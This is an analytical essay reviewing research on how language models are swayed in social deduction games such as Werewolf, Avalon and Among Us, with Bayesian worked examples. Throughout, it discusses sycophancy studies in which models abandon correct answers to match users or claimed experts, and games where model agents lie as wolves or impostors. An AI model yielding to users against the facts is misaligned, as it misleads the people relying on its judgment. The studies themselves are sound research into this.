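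Their most powerful phrasing seems to contradict this. When the user wrote that "we" thought a wrong answer was right and asked what "we" thought, accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. Citing an unnamed expert lowered it by 16 points. Li and colleagues' friendly speakers used inclusive language too, but gained nothing from it. However, a question about what "we" think has a literal answer, which the user had just given, so some models may have been reporting the group's opinion instead of judging the facts. A villager who says "let's stick together" doesn't change the question the other players have to answer.

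Who is speaking may matter too. Maraia and colleagues studied deference to users, whom companies train models to help. A player in Werewolf is one of several rivals, some of whom the prompt describes as liars. The model may give less weight to how polished a player sounds because it expects every player to try to persuade it. A direct test would present the same false claim in the same two registers, both as a user's opinion and as another player's.

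Competing voices could have a similar effect, since a villager reads several speeches and a record of votes, whereas a user's opinion is often the only one in the prompt. But uncertainty should make villagers easier to sway. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models generally yield more to users who present themselves as experts, and that in GPT-5.4 and Olmo 3.1 32B, uncertainty increased yielding more when users did so. Villagers are nearly always uncertain, so the lack of an effect in the replays is more surprising than it would be on questions a model can answer confidently.

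Papers disagree about whether credentials make models more deferential. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's plain opinion is enough to trigger deference and that claimed expertise adds almost nothing. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that anyone can call themselves an expert, and argues that authority has a graded effect when it belongs to a third person with recognised institutional standing, as in "a board-certified physician thinks". The closest thing to a credential in Werewolf is a claim to be the Seer. The rewriter left such claims intact because they are part of the content.

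Finally, the experiments differ in how small an effect they can detect. The maths grades changed by around 1 to 3% on average. An equally small effect on votes would usually have gone undetected in 30 games of Werewolf, where chance alone changed at least 14% of votes. The findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The position of a claim can matter even when its wording stays the same. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) describes an experiment with five models in which moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised deference by up to 9.9 percentage points. In Li and colleagues' games, the sheriff sets the speaking order and speaks last. If the same effect occurs there, a wolf who becomes sheriff gains an advantage that changing vocabulary would not remove.

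### Why confidence is hard to classify

Seo and colleagues found that an opinion, whether right or wrong, influenced models least when it was introduced with "I am not very sure." Giving such an opinion less weight may be sensible, because stated certainty is part of a claim's content.

In a paired comparison, changing only a player's vocabulary should not change the listener's belief. The comparison cannot treat confidence the same way, because an ideal listener may change its mind when "player 4 may be a wolf" becomes "player 4 is certainly a wolf".

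Suppose that, over many games, 40% of hesitant accusations and 50% of confident ones correctly name a wolf. A listener who knows nothing else should then have a suspicion of 0.40 after a hesitant accusation and 0.50 after a confident one. A model that moves from 0.40 to 0.50 has responded correctly to the evidence. A model that moves to 0.70 has been swayed, and one that stays at 0.40 has missed the evidence in the speaker's confidence. An evaluator who expected confidence to make no difference would mark the move to 0.50 as an error and accept staying at 0.40 as correct.

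To apply this test, the evaluator needs to know how certainty relates to the truth in those games. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the answer, based on 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games between 12 models. Its main comparison covers only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, because special roles have different things to talk about.

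Wolves used both words expressing certainty and words expressing uncertainty slightly more often than villagers did. If we draw one wolf speech and one villager speech at random, the wolf's has the higher rate of certainty words about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Including the Seer and the other special roles raises this only to about 53%. Three human annotators also rated 392 speeches for confident claims with little basis and found no clear difference between the sides.

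A confident manner is therefore almost useless for telling the sides apart in these games, so listeners have no good reason to trust confident speakers more. But the word counts do not show whether confident accusations are more accurate than hesitant ones. An honest villager can be certain but wrong, and a wolf can sacrifice a teammate by confidently and correctly accusing it. Testing accuracy would require matching each accusation with the true role of the player it names.

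Hedged speech deserves the same treatment. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2. A model labelled 91% of the deceptive speeches as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements, and only 2% as outright falsehoods. If that is typical, much of the wolves' deception uses the style that Li and colleagues had to leave out.

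### What a single speech gives away

A whole speech is a better clue to the speaker's role than its certainty alone, which reveals little. Cui and colleagues gave five models one speech at a time and asked whether an ordinary wolf or an ordinary villager had made it. Each model first saw two labelled speeches from each side, which the same speaking model had made in other games. On 480 speeches, half from each side, the models were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

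The median judge of the five scored 66.7%. If it is equally accurate on both sides, its verdict of "wolf" doubles the odds that a player is a wolf (0.667 divided by 0.333). An observer in a seven-player game who starts at a probability of 0.33 should then move to 0.50, about the same shift as the accusation produced in the earlier worked example. Language models can therefore extract useful evidence from another model's speech, and a player who pays attention to it is not necessarily gullible.

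It is unclear how much of that evidence lies in the wording. The judges saw complete speeches, so they may have relied on whom a speaker accused or defended. Wolves know who their teammates are, which affects what they talk about. A separate classifier could tell the village side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, although neither group is hiding a wolf identity. This accuracy shows that roles talk differently, but it doesn't show that a model has detected a lie.

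Some apparent signs of lying can also depend on very few words. Wolves scored higher on a list of words for emotional intensity, but nearly all of the difference came from the Chinese word *tai* ("too"). Wolves used it in remarks such as calling two matching Seer reports "too much of a coincidence", an argument that reveals little about the speaker's feelings. Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 on Cui and colleagues' scale.

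The human annotators noticed more, rating wolves higher for over-explaining their defence and for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. Researchers could reword those speeches without changing any claims, then ask the judges again to see how much their accuracy depends on wording. Neutral summaries might lower that accuracy, and a model that read only summaries would lose a real clue along with the persuasive pressure.

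### When nearly every speech is a directive

Commands from other players, which a model may mistake for instructions, appear to be very common. Milkowski and Weninger classified 34,882 speeches from their Among Us games and report that 98% were directives. A directive tries to get someone to do something, such as a proposal that everyone check a certain room next. Directives made up 99.3% of crew members' speeches and 98.1% of impostors'.

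There is reason to doubt these figures. Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times, and it gave the same label all three times for only 40.9% of speeches. If each run had labelled 98% of speeches as directives, at least 94% would have received that label every time, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer as directives. Two human coders agreed on 72% of a sample of 50, so people also find it hard to tell directives from statements.

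Even if the true share is lower, the classification suggests that both sides give commands at about the same rate. If so, a speaker's use of commands is poor evidence of their side. A model also cannot obey every command it reads, since several players may demand different votes in the same meeting. It has to choose among them, perhaps based on the reasons given, who the speaker is, how many players agree or who spoke last.

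Ignoring all directives would hurt the crew. In these games, the crew won more often when directives made up a larger share of the talk. This is only a correlation, and crews that were already winning may have had more to coordinate. But villagers have to vote together to remove anyone, and a listener can learn from a proposal such as "vote for player 4" where a majority might form.

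## Trusting the accuser or the accusation

The Werewolf replays changed only the wording of a player's accusations. Yang and colleagues kept the wording fixed and measured how much an accusation sways a listener who already trusts or distrusts the accuser. They conclude that open-weight models believe accusations too readily. Only some of their results support this conclusion, because in several cases an ideal listener would have responded in much the same way.

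### Two measurements from one message

Seven open-weight models played 200 seven-player games against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the daytime talk and marked 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. It labelled a message a soft suspicion if the speaker only suggested that someone might be a wolf, and a direct accusation if the speaker said outright that someone was one. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 of the messages, and Claude's labels matched theirs on 144.

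For each message, the model under test takes the place of a surviving village-side player. It reads everything that player could know just before the message and rates the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It then rereads that history along with the message and its two ratings, and reports the belief shift, which is how far the message moved each rating, also from −3 to +3.

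The first ratings measure how well a model had worked out the roles from the game so far, and the belief shift measures how it responds to what another player says. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 29 open-weight models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models have between 1 billion (1B) and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does.

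Before the message, models with up to 4B parameters rated true wolves an average of 0.80 points higher than true villagers. The gap was about 1.3 points for models above 10B, so larger models drew better conclusions from the same history.

The gap measures more than deduction, however. The history is mostly speeches, and a model could score well on the second day just by believing an honest Seer on the first. The observer could also be the Seer and already have one of the answers. Six of the seven models that played the games were also tested, and all six have at least 20B parameters, so some of the larger models were judging copies of themselves. This may have made the speakers easier to interpret.

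### How far accusations moved the models

A direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 points on average if the accuser was on the village side and by 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. A soft suspicion raised it by 0.49 points if it came from the village side and by 0.30 if it came from a wolf. Suspicion of the accuser fell in all four cases, by between 0.34 and 0.57 points.

Yang and colleagues then grouped the results by how the model had rated the accuser beforehand. They counted accusers rated −3 or −2 as trusted and those rated +2 or +3 as distrusted. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the target, with soft and direct accusations combined.

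| Models tested | Trusted villager | Trusted wolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, up to 4B | +0.78 | +0.72 | +0.37 | +0.30 |
| Open-weight, 30B or more | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.10 | −0.12 |
| All 40 open-weight configurations | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.33 | +0.14 |
| Six closed models | +0.63 | +0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

In the open-weight models, accusations from trusted wolves did as much damage to their targets as accusations from trusted villagers, and even those from distrusted players had some effect on average. Yang and colleagues take the first result to mean that models accept an accusation without considering that a trusted speaker may be mistaken or lying. They conclude from the second that accusations influence models even when the source has lost all credibility, although larger models resist better.

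### What the accusations were worth

A listener cannot see which side an accuser is on. If it trusts two accusers equally and they offer equally good reasons, it should respond to both the same way, even if one of them later turns out to be a wolf. So the nearly equal shifts of 0.94 and 0.96 are not, by themselves, evidence of credulity. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the same point about changes of mind in general. They would judge a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right.

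Whether the shifts were too large depends on how accurate the accusers were. Yang and colleagues report average shifts for true accusations, which name a wolf, for false ones, and for both combined, which is enough to calculate the share that were true. For example, accusations from trusted villagers shifted the models of 30B or more by 0.92 points when true, 1.08 when false and 0.96 overall, so about three quarters of those accusations must have been true. Most of the other averages imply that 60 to 75% of the villagers' accusations were true, compared with about 11% of the wolves'.

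The invented rates in the earlier worked example come close to this. Among accusations of someone other than the observer, they make 67% of the villagers' and 6% of the wolves' true, so the example is a fair guide to these games. If *w* is the chance that player A is a wolf, the same rates give:

suspicion of B before A's accusation = 0.4 − 0.2*w*

suspicion of B afterwards = (0.12 − 0.11*w*) / (0.18 − 0.018*w*)

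| Chance that A is a wolf | Suspicion of B before | Suspicion of B after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 65% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

A's accusation should make a listener more suspicious of B unless the listener is at least about 69% sure that A is a wolf. An ideal listener would therefore share several of the models' habits. It would suspect the target more after most accusations, with the largest increases when it trusted the accuser. Wolves' accusations would sway it less than villagers' overall, because it would have started to distrust some of the wolves. If it only mildly distrusted an accuser, it might still become slightly more suspicious of the target.

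### Distrust that changes too little

The small positive shifts for distrusted accusers are harder to excuse because the distrust seems to have been justified in most cases. We can roughly estimate how often from the published confidence intervals, since an average over more cases has a narrower interval. If the models' answers varied about equally for both kinds of accuser, wolves made up roughly two thirds of the accusers that the smallest models distrusted and nine tenths of those that models with 30B or more parameters distrusted.

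When suspicion of the accuser is two thirds, an accusation should leave suspicion of the target almost unchanged. The smallest models still raised their suspicion of the target by 0.30 to 0.37 points, more than two fifths of the rise for a trusted accuser. When suspicion of the accuser is nine tenths, suspicion of the target should fall by 0.09, about 40% of the rise that a well-trusted accuser should produce. When the accuser was a distrusted wolf, the models of 30B or more reduced their suspicion of the target by 0.12 points, only about an eighth of the rise they reported for trusted wolves. These comparisons are approximate because the models' seven-step scale need not correspond to probabilities, but they suggest that the larger models had learned to ignore a wolf's accusation and seldom used it as evidence that the target was innocent.

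Philosophers have modelled both of these responses. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two Bayesian accounts of testimony. In one, an unreliable source makes claims at random, so the listener learns nothing from them. In the other, a source can be "anti-reliable", and the listener should believe the opposite of what it says. A wolf that avoids accusing its partner is anti-reliable in this sense.

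A wolf can exploit models that believe the opposite of what a distrusted player says. In the few cases where a distrusted wolf accused its real partner, the models with at least 30B parameters became 0.29 points less suspicious of the partner. An exposed wolf could therefore protect its partner by accusing it.

### Too much credit for accusing

The drop in suspicion of the accuser is the hardest result to explain as the behavior of an ideal listener. In the worked example, an accusation lowers an ideal listener's suspicion of the accuser from 0.33 to 0.31, a sixth as much as it raises suspicion of the target. The models lowered their suspicion of the accuser about half as much as they raised suspicion of the target after direct accusations, and by more than they raised it after soft ones.

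Even the small drop in the example may be too large for these games. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that wolves made about half of the marked statements, although they usually made up only 33 to 40% of the players the observer could hear. If so, accusing someone was a slight sign of being a wolf, and suspicion of accusers should have risen a little.

The error could be a wrong inference about motives. A model that expects wolves to keep quiet will trust anyone who takes a clear position, which is valid reasoning from a false belief about how wolves behave. Or the model may be trusting a source too much because it sounds helpful. Asking each model for its assumptions, or telling it the true rates before it reads the message, would help distinguish these explanations.

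The smallest models also became less suspicious of accusers they distrusted, by 0.56 points for wolves and 0.97 for villagers. The scale may explain part of this drop. A player already rated +3 cannot sensibly be rated more suspicious, so a careless answer can only err downward. But the models of 30B or more faced the same limit and became more suspicious, by 0.47 and 0.39 points respectively.

### Whether trust replaced checking

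A listener cannot see an accuser's role, but it can check the accusation against the public record. If it does, it should respond more to true accusations than to false ones, even when it trusts both accusers.

When the models had no firm view of a village-side accuser, true accusations raised suspicion of the target by 0.82 points and false ones by only 0.51. When they trusted the accuser, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.94 for true accusations and 0.96 for false ones. For trusted wolves, false accusations had a slightly larger effect than true ones, 0.97 against 0.89. This supports the charge better than the equal shifts for villagers and wolves do, because it suggests that models examine a claim less closely once they trust the accuser.

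Models tend to rate true wolves as suspicious before anyone accuses them, so a more innocent explanation is that these ratings have less room to rise. That would shrink the response to true accusations in every group, perhaps most for trusted accusers if the models trusted them because they had already named the same suspects. Comparing true and false accusations against targets with the same initial rating would settle this.

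The stronger response to direct accusations is also ambiguous. Stated certainty is part of a claim's content, so models may be right to move twice as far for a direct accusation. But the benchmark's published results do not give the accuracy of soft and direct accusations separately. In the Chinese-language games that Cui and colleagues studied, words expressing certainty hardly distinguished wolves from villagers. Being direct multiplied wolves' effect on the target by about 2.5, compared with 2 for villagers.

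### Six closed models in an appendix

Yang and colleagues list not testing closed frontier models as a limitation, but an appendix reports a preliminary test of six: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the message, these models rated true wolves 2.01 points higher than true villagers. None of them had played in the recorded games, so familiarity with their own speech cannot explain why they did better than the open-weight models.

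They also responded very differently to wolves. A wolf's direct accusation lowered suspicion of the target by 0.13 points and raised suspicion of the wolf by 0.50, while a villager's raised suspicion of the target by 0.52. The general claim that models are credulous therefore doesn't apply to this group, though a wolf that had won a model's trust could still raise suspicion of its target by 0.81 points.

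These models may have the opposite weakness. When they wrongly distrusted an honest villager who then accused someone, they became 1.14 points more suspicious of the villager and 0.46 points less suspicious of the target. Most accusations from villagers were true, so lowering suspicion of the target would often have protected a wolf. An honest Seer who has lost the village's trust would make things worse by naming a wolf, much as in the two Foaster games where the village voted out a truthful Seer. Collins and colleagues note that groups whose members treat each other as anti-reliable can quickly drift to opposite extremes.

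### The model's own rating as an anchor

In the second step, the model sees the ratings it has just given. Yang and colleagues included them to focus the model on the new message, and they acknowledge that this may anchor its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured such an effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it another model's supposed answer in most conditions, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it could see it. If the same thing happened in Werewolf, the published shifts understate how easily the models are moved.

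The question itself may instead encourage models to report a change, because asking how far a message moved a rating implies that the rating should have moved. The benchmark has no control in which the message says nothing of interest, such as a player passing their turn. Even so, models often reported no change, answering zero in about a third of cases for the smallest and over 40% for those above 10B parameters.

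A second version of the test could ask the model for a fresh rating after the message without showing it the first one. Yang and colleagues worry that the model would then reassess the whole game. A control replay that asks for the rating again with no new message would show how much of the difference between the two ratings comes from this reassessment.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave more weight to advice that contradicted their first answer than a Bayesian listener would, given the adviser's stated accuracy. An accusation against a player the model considers innocent similarly contradicts the model's existing view. Splitting the benchmark's results by the model's initial rating of the accused player would show whether such accusations have an outsized effect.

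### Claimed expertise

Yang and colleagues cite *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) as showing that models believe sources that claim to be experts. In its experiment, four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The prompt added that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer, and described them as friends, domain experts or other language models. The others' answer was right half the time, regardless of how the prompt described them.

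With nine respondents who were all wrong, the models followed experts far more often than other language models:

| Type of question | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards the person in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, when the person was an expert, and in only 28 to 40% when the person was a friend.

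Bajaj and Tiganj made the labels uninformative, but the models could not know that. On the reading questions, the models were right nearly 90% of the time without help. If experts are also right 90% of the time, one who disagrees should reduce a model's confidence in its answer to about 50%, and nine who reached their answers independently should make it almost certain that it is wrong. By that standard, the models followed nine experts too rarely, only about a third of the time. The experiment shows that models take the source into account, as an ideal listener would, but it cannot show that they trust experts too much.

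The same reservation applies to *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), which tested 11 open models with advisers at four levels of seniority. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% on medical exam questions without advice. Wrong suggestions from a first-year medical student lowered its score by 2 points, and wrong suggestions from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36, but the physician's correct suggestions raised it by 38.

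Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, come closer to isolating overtrust, because their models could check the answer in an excerpt they were given. An unnamed assistant and one "specialized in the domain" gave the same two-sentence argument against the model's answer. The specialist label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models, and by 2.0 points on average in four newer ones. The label therefore adds fairly little once the model has the evidence and the argument.

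They also show when it pays to reconsider at all. If a model is right with probability *a*, it gains accuracy on yes-or-no questions only if:

(share of wrong answers it reverses) / (share of right answers it reverses) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

A model that is right 90% of the time becomes more accurate by changing its answers only if it reverses wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it reverses right ones. For a villager who is right about 60% of the other players, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. Openness to persuasion is therefore less harmful in Werewolf than on questions that a model can nearly always answer correctly alone.

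In Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts, the user vouches for the experts. A player who claims to be the Seer has nobody to vouch for them, and *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) points out that such a claim can raise both the chance that the player is the Seer and the chance that the player is a wolf. Suppose a real Seer announces "I am the Seer, and B is a wolf" in 10% of games, each wolf does so in 5%, and nobody else ever does. For a villager with six other players to consider, the announcement raises the chance that the speaker is the Seer from 17% to 50%, and the chance that the speaker is a wolf from 33% to 50%. The villager should then put the chance that B is a wolf at slightly over 50%.

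A single rating from −3 to +3 would show only that the speaker looks more like a wolf. A lower suspicion rating could come from too much trust in the speaker or from a lower estimate of how often wolves bluff. Yang and colleagues leave role claims to future work, and studying them would require asking the model for the probability of each role.

### Sources declared worthless

All of these experiments leave the listener to guess how reliable the speaker is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed the guesswork by stating it. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor with a declared accuracy *r*. If the predictor's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, Bayes' rule says that the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer (the natural logarithm of its odds) by:

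ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

The log-odds of the hinted answer should stay the same when the predictor's accuracy, *r*, is 25%, the accuracy of guessing, and should fall when *r* is lower. Yet Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the hint even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but it increased the shift by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44, which multiplies the odds by 1.6.

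In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, both models belong to the smallest group, those that kept following accusers they distrusted. Because the prompt stated the source's accuracy or hostile intent, a mistaken estimate of how often such sources tell the truth is unlikely to explain the models' errors. This makes overtrust the more likely explanation for their behaviour in Werewolf too. The models could move away from an answer when a professor told them it was wrong, but they failed when they had to infer that a bad source's support counts against an answer.

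Larger models can make that kind of inference in simple settings but do much worse in cluttered ones. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of people with different incentives recommending a product. Models without step-by-step reasoning matched a rational listener closely, with correlations above 0.78. The correlation fell below 0.2 on transcripts of real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, but rose substantially when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. A long Werewolf transcript is more like the YouTube transcripts than the simple descriptions. A reminder to consider what the accuser would gain if they were a wolf would test whether the open-weight models can't make the inference or just don't make it unprompted.

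A reminder that only made models more suspicious would be a poor remedy. Shapira and colleagues tested models on questions where half of the user's suggestions were correct, and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 still adopted them only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. In Werewolf, a wolf would have trouble fooling a listener like Opus 5, but the real Seer would have almost as much trouble convincing it.

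## Testing deduction with the talk removed or checked against the facts

An evaluator can also remove the players' talk and give the model only a record of the game's events. If the model still reaches the wrong conclusion, persuasion did not cause the mistake.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give an example from a version of Avalon without special roles. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob went on the first mission and Carol and Dave on the second, and both missions failed. A mission fails only if an evil player sabotages it, so each pair contains exactly one evil player. Eve, who went on neither mission, must be good.

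In a sample answer, a language model gave each of the five players a 50% chance of being evil, which implies an average of 2.5 evil players. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed the puzzle, though larger models solved it. Because the puzzle contains no speeches, these failures are failures of reasoning.

### A separate program for working out roles

Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL, in which the language model talks and a separate program works out who is evil. The agent always plays on the good side, in six-player games with two evil players.

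1. A small neural network reads the public record: who went on each mission, who voted for the team and whether the mission failed. It estimates each player's chance of being evil, having learned from more than 100,000 online games with the chat left out.
2. The language model reads the chat and decides whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns that answer into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where β sets how much the talk counts.
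3. The program combines the two estimates under the rule that exactly two players are evil.
4. After the first round, the agent approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil. The language model writes messages that fit these beliefs.

The third step uses a method called max-product belief propagation. It finds the most likely evil pair that includes a player and the most likely pair that doesn't, and compares them:

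belief that A is evil = best score with A evil / (best score with A evil + best score with A good)

Suppose the estimates for the five other players, A to E, are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. As odds, these are 1.5, 1, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.25, and a pair's score is the product of its two odds. The best pair with A is A and B, which scores 1.5. The best pair without A is B and C, which scores 0.67. The belief that A is evil is therefore 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67), or 0.69. This shortcut comes close to the 0.65 that weighing all ten possible pairs would give.

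In this step, only the rule about numbers links one player's role to another's, so GRAIL can miss an important inference. Suppose Bob says something in the puzzle that triples the odds that he is evil. His probability of being evil should rise from 0.50 to 0.75, and Alice's should fall to 0.25, because only one of them can be evil. GRAIL's method would leave Alice's at 0.50, because it pairs Bob equally well with Alice, Carol or Dave. A better program could therefore deduce more from the same games.

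### What the program replaced besides the talk

The fairest comparison for GRAIL is with ReCon, an earlier agent that relies on prompting, because both ran on GPT-4.1. In 80 games against four kinds of evil team, good teams of GRAIL agents won 60 and good teams of ReCon agents won 34. Teams of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, won 57, only three fewer than GRAIL.

Rahimirad and colleagues then removed the chat from GRAIL's beliefs by setting β to zero. Even with the small Llama 3.1 8B writing the messages, these agents won 75% of their games. When the beliefs came only from the language model's judgments, the win rate dropped sharply as the model got smaller.

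GRAIL differs from the small models in several ways besides how it handles the chat, so its gain might not mean that the chat misled them. The neural network supplies knowledge of how players in each role tend to act, the program does the arithmetic, and a fixed rule casts the vote. Any of these could explain the gain. The experiments did not include a language model that reads the record without the chat and then chooses its own vote, which is the comparison needed to tell whether the chat misled the small models.

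An analysis in the paper's appendix comes closer. Rahimirad and colleagues took finished games and recalculated GRAIL's beliefs with different values of β, the weight given to the language model's judgments, while keeping everything else the same. With Llama 8B, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the accuracy of the beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76, so the small model's judgments made the beliefs worse. With Llama 405B, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

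Rahimirad and colleagues scored those judgments by F1, which is high only if a model suspects most of the evil players and few of the good ones. Raising suspicion of all five other players every time would score 0.57. The 8B model scored lower than that (0.47), the 70B model slightly higher (0.60) and the 405B model clearly higher (0.73). The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the prompt told them to leave suspicion unchanged when they lacked evidence, which lowers F1.

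But the small model may not have been swayed. The prompt for these judgments also contained the results of earlier missions and an instruction to consider the votes. The model could have misread the record, misunderstood the chat or believed a liar, and any of these would lower the score.

The games in which the language model made every decision give more direct evidence of persuasion. In these, Llama 405B won less often than Llama 70B. Rahimirad and colleagues read the chat and found good players complying with evil players' requests, such as "I should be in the party," which looks like obeying a command. But they do not report how often this happened and did not replay those moments without the request. GRAIL cannot fail in quite this way, because a request can affect its vote only by changing its beliefs.

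### Games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL with students who did not know that some players were programs. In each game, two people played the evil side against a good team of one person and three agents. The good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL agents and 4 of 15 with agents using OpenAI's o4-mini, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). The comparison used o4-mini, which had done worse than DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier games, because the connection to DeepSeek-R1 was too slow and unreliable for live play.

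GRAIL judged whether a proposed team contained an evil player more accurately than the people did. It was less certain about people than about language models, and the language model's judgments changed its beliefs about people more. The students' chat apparently contained useful evidence about their roles that their votes and missions did not. A test that removes the chat also removes this evidence, so a model could do worse without it even if it deduces well.

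### Comparing speech with the game's log

GRAIL could vote well and still make false statements. Its messages contradicted the game record 9% of the time with Llama 405B and 25% of the time with Llama 8B. In one example, a player blames Jane for a failed mission that she was not on. A listener who believed this would be reasoning from a false premise, even if its logic was sound.

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks for such errors in a game similar to Among Us, with ten rooms and six players, one of them the impostor. The game's software logs every player's location at each moment. GPT-5.5 splits each speech into separate claims, for example that the speaker saw Diana in Security, and a program compares the claims with the log. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games in different combinations, and the crew won 76% of them.

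When the crew made checkable claims about where players were and whom they saw, about 15% were false. The crew has no reason to lie, so most of these false claims are probably errors of perception or memory. In games between copies of GPT-5.5, the share of false claims was 12.4% when the players received images of the map and 17.4% when they had only a written description, so misreading images isn't the main cause.

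The exact share of false claims depends on which model extracts the claims. For the same GPT-5.5 games, the share was 12.4% when GPT-5.5 extracted the claims and 21.4% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. A human check of 200 claims extracted by GPT-5.5 found only one error.

Talk may also cause some errors that look like poor memory. In one game, a crew member claimed to have seen Diana leave Security alive, although she was already dead, and added that this fitted Alice's account of seeing Diana in the next room. The crew member may have confused two moments or adjusted its memory to agree with Alice. Asking for its account before anyone spoke would help distinguish these explanations.

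### Where an accusation comes from

Yuan and colleagues also sort accusations by the evidence available to the accuser:

| Label | Share | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observed | 45.0% | The accuser had some first-hand basis, such as seeing the accused, being at the scene of the killing or calling the meeting |
| Derived from testimony | 43.4% | The accuser had no such basis, but someone had already named the accused in that meeting |
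| Unsupported | 11.5% | Neither |

A directly observed accusation can be wrong, and the accuser may not have seen a killing. In all but two combinations of models, fewer than half of all accusations named the impostor. The published definition doesn't exclude the impostor's accusations, which are always false, so the crew's accuracy may be higher.

The testimony label shows only that someone else named the accused first. The second accuser may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would add evidence, or merely repeated the charge.

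Some unsupported accusations may involve reasonable deduction. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a player accuses Bob "based on route and timing" without having seen anyone. If the other players' accounts of their movements implied that only Bob could have reached the body, the player would be reasoning well from testimony. The accusation would still count as unsupported if no one had named Bob before.

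The log is most useful for tracing a single mistake. Suppose a crew member votes out Bob, who is innocent, because Bob was supposedly in Electrical when Eve died there.

- If the voter claims to have seen Bob there and the log puts him elsewhere, the error is in perception or memory.
- If another player placed Bob there falsely, the voter relied on false testimony. This is a failure only if the voter had good reason to doubt the claim, for example because it had been in Electrical itself and had not seen Bob.
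- If Bob really was there, the facts were right and the error is in the inference. The voter may have overlooked that two other players were there as well.

The log doesn't show which claim caused the vote. To find out, the evaluator could correct a claim, replay the vote, and compare the result with control replays.

Checking a statement against the log can show that it is false, but not why the player made it. *AVCORP* (2026) tries to connect what players say with why they say it, using a version of Avalon with only good and evil players.

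### Lies that the crew could have caught

Yuan and colleagues report that the crew voted out the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which the impostor told a verifiable lie. They interpret the remaining cases as the crew failing to deduce what the available evidence showed. But a lie counts as verifiable if the log can disprove it, and the players cannot see the log. If the impostor falsely claims to have been alone in the medical bay, and nobody else went there, the crew may have no way to know that the claim is false.

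The crew's errors also make the impostor's lies harder to recognise. About 22% of the impostor's checkable claims were false, compared with 15% of the crew's claims about places and sightings. These rates cover different kinds of claims, but if we compare them directly, one false claim should multiply the odds that its speaker is the impostor by only about 1.5. With five other players alive, that would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.27, which is hardly enough to justify a vote.

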